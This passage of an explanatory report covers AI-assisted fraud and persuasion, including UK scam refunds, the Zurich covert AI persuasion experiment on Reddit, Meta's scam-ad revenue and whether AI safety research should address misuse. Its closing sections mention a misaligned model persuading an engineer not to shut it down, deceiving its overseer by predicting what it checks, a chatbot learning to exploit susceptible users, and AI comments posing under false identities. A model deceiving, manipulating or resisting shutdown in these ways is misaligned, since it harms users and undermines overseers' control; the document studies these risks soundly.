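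The scheme's financial costs and benefits are also close. It costs banks an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. That becomes a range from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain if Frontier Economics also counts an estimated £18 million fall in scams that victims had not yet reported and attributes a £39 million rise in scam payments sent abroad to the scheme. It still considers a net benefit likely, because fraud might have grown without the scheme and its estimates exclude the distress that victims avoid.

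These results are least informative about romance-baiting. Frontier Economics cites a claims company's finding that victims of investment scams take up to 18 months on average to report them, and the evaluation covered only 12 months of scams. Victims who delay could also lose their refund, since they have to notify the bank within 13 months. Many of these scams also use cryptocurrency, and the scheme excludes payments to crypto exchanges and transfers between a person's own accounts. A victim who first buys cryptocurrency in her own name and then sends it to the fraudster may therefore get no refund.

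These exclusions help explain why success rates vary so much with the measure. Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) gives a refund rate of 88% by value, but that leaves out claims the banks judged ineligible, which the 65% figure includes. Frontier Economics found refund rates from 21% to 94% at different banks, partly because the banks record their data differently.

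However, losses from authorised payment scams rose 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The banks' trade body, UK Finance, counts claims when banks close them, so some of these scams happened before then, and its figures include payments outside the scheme. The rise does not contradict the earlier fall, but it is unclear whether the fall lasted.

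### Do refunds make people careless?

Banks have warned that people who expect a refund will take less care, and that fraudsters will target countries where victims are less cautious. In its *ABA statement on Scam Prevention Framework* (2026), the Australian Banking Association asks that the new rules make Australia a less attractive target and continue to encourage customers to protect themselves.

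The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) has so far seen no indication that people in Britain have become significantly less careful. British banks can reject a reimbursement claim if the customer ignored clear warnings or was otherwise grossly careless, and they rejected about 2% of claims for lack of caution in early 2026. FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week* reports that victims who got their money back told the regulator they felt more vigilant afterwards.

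Banks rejected few claims under the caution rule, but this does not prove that customers were careful. Banks told Frontier Economics that the rule was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the refund rule, and it can't affect the behaviour of people who have never heard of it, so it could still make people careless as awareness grows. But a refund does not remove every reason for caution, because victims of romance scams also lose a relationship they believed was real.

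A related worry is that people will claim for frauds that never happened. Banks rejected only 0.5% of claims by value for this reason, although a few banks suspect more false claims than they can prove.

British banks' stronger objection is that they pay for fraud that starts elsewhere. Frontier Economics cites figures that attribute 69% of cases and 30% of losses to online platforms, and 12% of cases and 31% of losses to calls and texts. Yet neither platforms nor telecoms firms share the cost of refunds. One reply is that the bank is the last company able to stop the payment, but that justifies making banks pay only part of the cost. A platform with no share of the loss also has less reason to remove a fraudster's account quickly.

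### Fraudsters in other countries

The AI Act covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output. That gives regulators some power over a foreign app with European customers, but hardly any over a scam compound in Myanmar. Rules on banks avoid part of this problem, because a British bank can block a payment even if nobody identifies the fraudster.

Fraudsters can respond by moving payments outside the rules. International payment scams against British consumers grew from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the refund scheme caused all of that increase, the increase would offset about half of the £73 million fall in domestic scams. However, the international and domestic figures count scams by different dates, and nobody knows how much of the increase the scheme caused. Scam payments to crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million over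 the same period, but that growth began before the scheme.

Governments could extend refunds to foreign transfers, but the victim's bank would then have to bear the whole loss or recover half of it from a bank outside the regulator's jurisdiction. Delaying unusual foreign payments might be more practical. The EU reform similarly protects customers who set their own spending limits by making them wait, by default, four hours before a higher limit takes effect. This could stop a phone scam that depends on immediate payment, but a scammer who has spent two months building a relationship with the victim can wait that long.

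## How responsibility divides among academics, platforms and AI safety researchers

Companies that could help stop an attack usually see only part of it. A developer may see the attacker's drafts, a dating site sees whom he contacts, and a bank sees a payment to a stranger.

| Step | Who can see it | Who can stop it cheaply | Who now bears the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learn about the target | The platform, if he collects many profiles; the developer, if he uses its service | The platform, for bulk collection; nobody, for one public profile | The target, who loses privacy |
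| Tailor the approach | The developer or hosting company | Hardly anyone, because it looks like ordinary writing | The target, though she has lost no money yet |
| Win trust | The platform and the target; sometimes the developer | The platform, by closing false accounts | The target, in time and affection |
| Obtain something | The target, her phone and her bank | The bank, by delaying or refusing a payment | Usually the target; in Britain, the banks for most domestic transfers |

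The table describes an outside attacker. An operator with a hidden goal sees all four steps itself and could stop them by changing its chatbot's instructions.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. By that standard, platforms should deal with false accounts and banks with suspicious payments. A rival view is that whoever profits from fraud should pay for it, which would put more of the cost on platforms that sell advertising to scammers. Some people would leave the matter to the target because she decides to send the money, though she can't see the first two steps of the fraud and sees only one of the fraudster's conversations.

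Platforms are the clearest mismatch in the table, because they can often act cheaply but rarely pay for the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that closing a suspicious account costs a platform $5, including business lost when it closes an honest account by mistake, and prevents an average of $100 in fraud. A platform that bears none of the loss saves $5 by doing nothing. If it had to pay more than 5% of the loss, closing the account would be cheaper. Even a small share of liability could therefore change what a platform does.

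### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

Academics don't appear in the table, but everyone in it relies on their measurements to decide which steps matter. Academics can also do harm while measuring. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies they find convincing.

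The team's draft summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of AI reply. Generic replies were based only on the post. Personalised replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. A researcher reviewed every comment before it appeared.

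| Reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI trained on past winners | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The gap between AI and human replies is hard to interpret. The team commented on 1,061 posts but dropped those that later disappeared from the forum, leaving 478. If people tended to delete posts when a debate went a certain way, that would distort the result. The human figure also averages over everyone who replied directly to a post, however carelessly. Still, the personalised replies did better than about 99% of frequent commenters, so the models were probably persuasive by the forum's standards.

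Profiling the posters added only 1.2 percentage points. If the three groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −7 to +10 points, so the researchers learned almost nothing about whether profiling makes a message more persuasive, even though they had inferred people's ethnicity and politics without their consent.

The comments also contained invented life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter, among others. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators released with Reddit's permission. They found that 43% claimed a social, professional or personal identity, which was always false because a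 program had written the comments.

The study's planned instructions forbade the model to lie about facts but allowed it to make up a persona and a past, according to a document quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. That distinction makes little sense on a forum where people offer their own experience as evidence. The invented personas also weaken the study's findings, because a poster may have awarded a delta either for a good argument or because a supposed abuse survivor had made it. The released archive doesn't record which comments belonged to which version of the experiment.

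### The complaint and the university's response

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators informed users on 26 April and complained to the university. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that a university ethics commission investigated and formally warned the principal investigator. The moderators also wanted the university to block publication. The university replied that it had no power to do so, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the project yielded "important insights" and the risks were minimal.

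The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, at first apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments but defended the study as too important not to do. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that people may stop debating on the forum if they suspect they are arguing with bots.

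Reddit's chief legal officer announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the team, as 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers then apologised more fully. They said they would not publish the results and had permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

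The university later gave a different account, saying that responsibility lies with the researchers because the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the study only afterwards. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university's ethics committee had reviewed the project that April and called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging". The committee advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to follow Reddit's rules.

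In its draft, however, the team says that the university's ethics committee approved the study. Both accounts may be accurate, because the committee's recommendations were not binding, so the researchers could treat its review as approval while ignoring its advice. The committee has since said that it will review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before researchers experiment on them.

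### Did the experiment have to be secret?

The researchers argued that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible. They had a point about realism, because paid volunteers who know they are in an experiment may behave differently from people on a forum. ChangeMyView users also ask to be persuaded, which the researchers could cite in their defense, but those users had asked for honest arguments and had not agreed to false testimony or to having a model guess their ethnicity.

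Other researchers have withheld some information from participants and still obtained their consent. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people agreed to join a study and then debated a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot argued for conspiracy theories. The researchers warned participants beforehand that they might read inaccurate information, and gave everyone who heard the case for a conspiracy a corrective debriefing before they left. The Zurich team's debriefing, by contrast, reached posters through an announcement by volunteer moderators up to five months after they had read the comments, and anyone who had left the forum by then could easily have missed it.

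Researchers can study covert persuasion over several weeks with volunteers. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, the chatbot began covertly arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the topic fit the conversation. Others used an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

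| | Shift in attitude | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

Covert persuasion did little, mainly because basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40% of the group still never saw it mentioned. These findings make it less worrying that an operator might try to change users' politics through a general-purpose chatbot, but they are much less reassuring about the budgeting app, because its users open it to talk about debt.

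The experiment by Velez and colleagues used volunteers on a research app, so it couldn't answer one of the Zurich team's questions, whether a forum would notice AI accounts among its members. The Zurich team reported that no user said they suspected AI, but Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed the experiment. A study run with Reddit's knowledge could have measured that detection properly, and the moderators say they are happy to help researchers who ask first.

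In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says that taking part in research is a service, so people have to know about the risks even when those are low. Many of these studies don't meet that standard. A general consent form, such as one warning that some information may be false, comes closer to it than telling participants nothing, although they still won't know exactly what they are agreeing to.

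### Using existing posts or invented people

Researchers can learn a good deal about persuasion without contacting anyone. OpenAI tested its models on a downloaded copy of ChangeMyView debates, and the forum's moderators compared this approach favourably with the Zurich study. People may still object to having their public posts studied. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes researchers who had ethics approval to study an online community but retracted their paper after members of the community complained.

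Researchers can study attribute inference without using real people's comments. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* introduces SynthPAI, a collection of more than 7,800 artificial Reddit comments. Language models wrote them while playing invented people with known ages, jobs and other traits. Human labellers marked which traits each comment revealed. People were barely better than chance at telling the comments from real ones. Tests of 18 language models on the artificial comments led to the same conclusions as tests on real data.

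SynthPAI is well suited to comparing models or testing anonymisation tools, and a leak of its data would not harm anyone's privacy. It is less suited to estimating how exposed real people are. A model that invents a nurse gives her the clues it associates with nurses, and another model trained on similar text may find those clues unusually easy to read. Real writers also break stereotypes. In the donated ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella studied, the model failed to identify a single user aged 45 or over, an error that might never have shown up with artificial users written to fit their ages. Estimating real people's exposure therefore still requires data donated by people who know what the researchers will do with it.

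### What to publish and whom to warn

Researchers who find a new attack also have to decide how much detail to publish. Hackenburg and colleagues published all the code and materials from their persuasion experiments, whereas Lermen and colleagues withheld theirs after showing that an agent could identify the people behind anonymous accounts. The difference is reasonable because a stalker could use a working identification tool immediately, while a persuasion experiment is mostly useful to someone with thousands of paid volunteers.

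Withholding code probably delays attackers more than it stops them, since others can assemble a similar tool from ordinary steps such as searching and summarising. Withholding it also prevents outsiders from checking the result, though sharing the code privately with a few independent teams would mostly solve that problem.

Staab and colleagues told OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta about their Reddit inference results before publishing them. Computer security researchers similarly report flaws privately so that companies can repair them before criminals learn of them. But attribute inference is hard to repair, because a developer can't stop a model from connecting hook turns with Melbourne without making it worse at answering questions about Melbourne. A warning can still help the developer look for accounts that process thousands of strangers' profiles. For deanonymisation, warning the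 platforms may be more useful, because they can limit how many profiles one visitor collects.

### False accounts and scraping

Meta says it removed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). That figure is weak evidence of how well users are protected, because it would rise if Meta got better at finding fraudsters or if more fraudsters arrived. A better measure would be the number of people an average scam account contacts before Meta closes it.

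After the Zurich experiment, Reddit improved its tools for detecting false accounts. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that Reddit also stepped up efforts to check that users are human. These measures should make fully automated accounts harder to run, but they would do little about scam compounds, where real people send the messages.

Platforms limit how fast one visitor can read their pages, and some sue scrapers, who use software to collect posts or profiles in bulk. Reddit sued Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity in 2025 over the use of its users' posts, and it began letting people hide their posts from their public profiles. Speed limits hinder someone who wants to search 89,000 accounts for a match, but not someone who already has a target and wants to read her last 100 comments.

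Restrictions on scraping also affect the people who study these threats. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports a preliminary finding that both companies failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. Besides privacy, platforms can have a commercial reason to restrict access. Reddit has an agreement that lets OpenAI train models on its users' posts, and such agreements are worth more if nobody can take the posts for free.

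### Meta's revenue from scam advertising

A platform can have a financial reason to tolerate fraud. In late 2025 Reuters published a series of reports based on internal Meta documents, which the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints. According to those documents:

- Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertising for scams and banned goods.
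- It estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, which earned it about $7 billion a year.
- In 2023, users of Facebook and Instagram filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96%.
- In early 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue.

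The reports from users are the most relevant to attacks on individuals. In those cases the target had already recognised the fraud and told the platform, so Meta did not need a better way of detecting it. The advertising figures are less relevant, since the documents don't show how many of the advertisers used language models. But an advertisement can start a long deception. Reuters describes one case in which advertisements led people into WhatsApp groups where fake investment advisers took over.

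Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. A company that wants to minimize harm should ban an advertiser when the chance of fraud times the harm of leaving a fraudster in place exceeds the chance of honesty times the harm of banning an honest business. By that rule, a 95% threshold is right only if banning an honest business is 19 times as harmful as leaving a fraudster in place (0.95 ÷ 0.05). If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%.

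Advertisers below the threshold had to pay more for their advertisements. Meta says this made them less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. Because of the higher price, Meta still earned more from each suspicious advertisement it showed.

Meta's advertising system also helps fraudsters find victims. It shows people more of what they click on, so someone who clicks on one scam advertisement is likely to see others. The fraudster doesn't need to infer that she is trusting or short of money. Similarly, the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues learned to single out susceptible users from their approval alone.

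Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach". He called the 10% estimate rough and too broad because it included many legitimate advertisements, but gave no corrected figure. He also said the 0.15% figure was not a hard limit, and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

The events in China are harder to explain as a selective reading. Scams and other banned content made up 19% of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue before a dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. A fall of ten percentage points is worth around $1.8 billion on annual sales of about $18 billion, so Meta seems to have been able to reduce the fraud, but at considerable cost.

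Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, according to its documents, far less than the $7 billion a year it earned from high-risk advertisements. Legal pressure has since grown. Stanciuc (2026), in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, reports that the Consumer Federation of America sued Meta in April 2026 and California's Santa Clara County followed in May. In October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue. It wants Meta to give up its profits from the advertisements.

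On 3 December 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act. *European Commission* (Smalley, 2026) reports the Commission's complaint that Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements, but that the risk stayed largely unchanged through four annual assessments. Meta firmly rejects the findings and can still contest them. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide revenue, which was more than $200 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine would exceed $12 billion. That is far more than the fines Meta had anticipated, but Meta's estimates suggest that high-risk scam advertisements would earn it about as much in less than two years.

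### Should AI safety researchers work on misuse?

AI safety researchers study how to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many focus mainly on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Such a model might manipulate people to achieve those aims, for example by persuading an engineer not to shut it down.

One position is that AI safety researchers should concentrate on misaligned models and leave fraud to specialists in security, privacy and consumer protection. Part of the reasoning comes from Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018), which calls an AI system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. By this definition, a model that writes a fraudster's love letters is aligned with the fraudster, and aligning it better with him would not help the target.

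*AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, because a model asked for a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from phishing. Together, the two essays make a good case for a division of labour, though neither argues that safety researchers should ignore fraud.

The evidence on romance scams mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Safety filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations that Gressel and colleagues tested, whereas a bank can block a payment without knowing who wrote the messages. Security teams and banks already have the data and experience to detect fraud, so an AI safety researcher who moved into that field would often repeat their work. The move would also leave fewer people to study misaligned models, which no bank or consumer agency is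 equipped to do.

The opposing view is that misuse and misalignment depend on the same abilities. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists deception and persuasion among the dangerous capabilities developers should test for. It recommends treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm through misuse or misalignment. *Language Models Model Us* similarly treats what a model infers about its user as a basis for sophisticated deception, whoever benefits from it.

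Knowing the listener may matter even more to a misaligned model than to a fraudster. A fraudster can drop anyone who doubts him, but a model that has to deceive the engineer who oversees it can't choose a more gullible one, so it would have to predict what that engineer believes and would check. Safety researchers therefore have a strong reason to study user models, even if fraudsters can often manage without them.

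However, the experiments with hidden goals measured what a chatbot can do to people when told to, not whether it would try on its own. The defences against misuse and misalignment also differ, because a developer can examine the internal activity and logs of its own misaligned model, but not those of an open model that an attacker runs at home.

| Work | Use against attackers | Use against misaligned models |
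| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring a model's effect on real people over several days | High | High |
| Reading the user model from internal activity | Low, unless whoever runs the model cooperates | High |
| Comparing how a chatbot treats different kinds of user | High against dishonest operators, low against outside fraudsters | High |
| Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests | Moderate | Low |
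| Detecting scam accounts and delaying payments | High | Very low |

These ratings are judgements, but they suggest a compromise. AI safety researchers have good reason to do the work in the first three rows, because it serves their own purpose and would also help the people targeted. They can leave the last row to platforms and banks. Refusal tests fall in between, and developers can run them routinely.

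The chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues is hard to classify as either misuse or misalignment. It had learned that some users approved of bad advice, with no attacker behind it and no plot of its own. A strict division between the two categories could leave nobody responsible for cases like this, although they may be the most likely to arise in ordinary products.

Some safety research can also help attackers. Testing whether a model can recognise credulous people requires data that pairs people's writing with measurements of their credulity. An attacker could use the same data to train a tool for finding victims. Researchers could reduce this risk by publishing the model's accuracy but keeping the data and any trained model private.

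### Work that nobody owns

Nobody has the job of putting the separate pieces of evidence together. WhatsApp's tip to OpenAI about the scam network near Poipet shows that doing so can help, but it depended on two companies choosing to cooperate. Australia's new framework will cover banks, telecoms firms and platforms, but not model developers. A shared system would need strict limits, because it would combine private messages with payment records, and a false match could cause an innocent person to lose both her accounts and her bank.

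Companies that rent out computing power for open models could notice that a customer is running hundreds of romantic conversations at once, but none of the schemes for refunding fraud victims requires these companies to pay.

No group is also clearly responsible for testing harm to individuals. OpenAI has dropped persuasion from its risk framework and Google DeepMind tracks it only for severe harm, so neither commits to measuring whether a new model would make a romance scam more effective. Academics could run such tests, but a study lasting several weeks with hundreds of people is expensive, and models change before journals publish the results. A public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which already reviews persuasion research, could repeat one standard test on each major release.

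Hardly anyone outside the companies can check whether a companion app treats lonely users differently from others. The European Commission accuses Meta and TikTok of obstructing access to data, but that access covers public posts, not private chats. Researchers could ask volunteers to donate their conversations, or message the app themselves as several invented users. Both methods would find obvious differences but might miss a pattern that affects only a few people in a hundred.

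Research outside universities is another gap. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes a growing mismatch between experiments on social media and the bodies that oversee them, because these experiments now raise questions of contract, privacy and AI law as well as research ethics. In the Zurich case, for example, the ethics committee could only give advice, the university says the lead researcher had already left, and Reddit learned what the accounts were for only after the experiment was over. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling of Reddit users, but first had to work out whether to investigate the university or the individual researchers.
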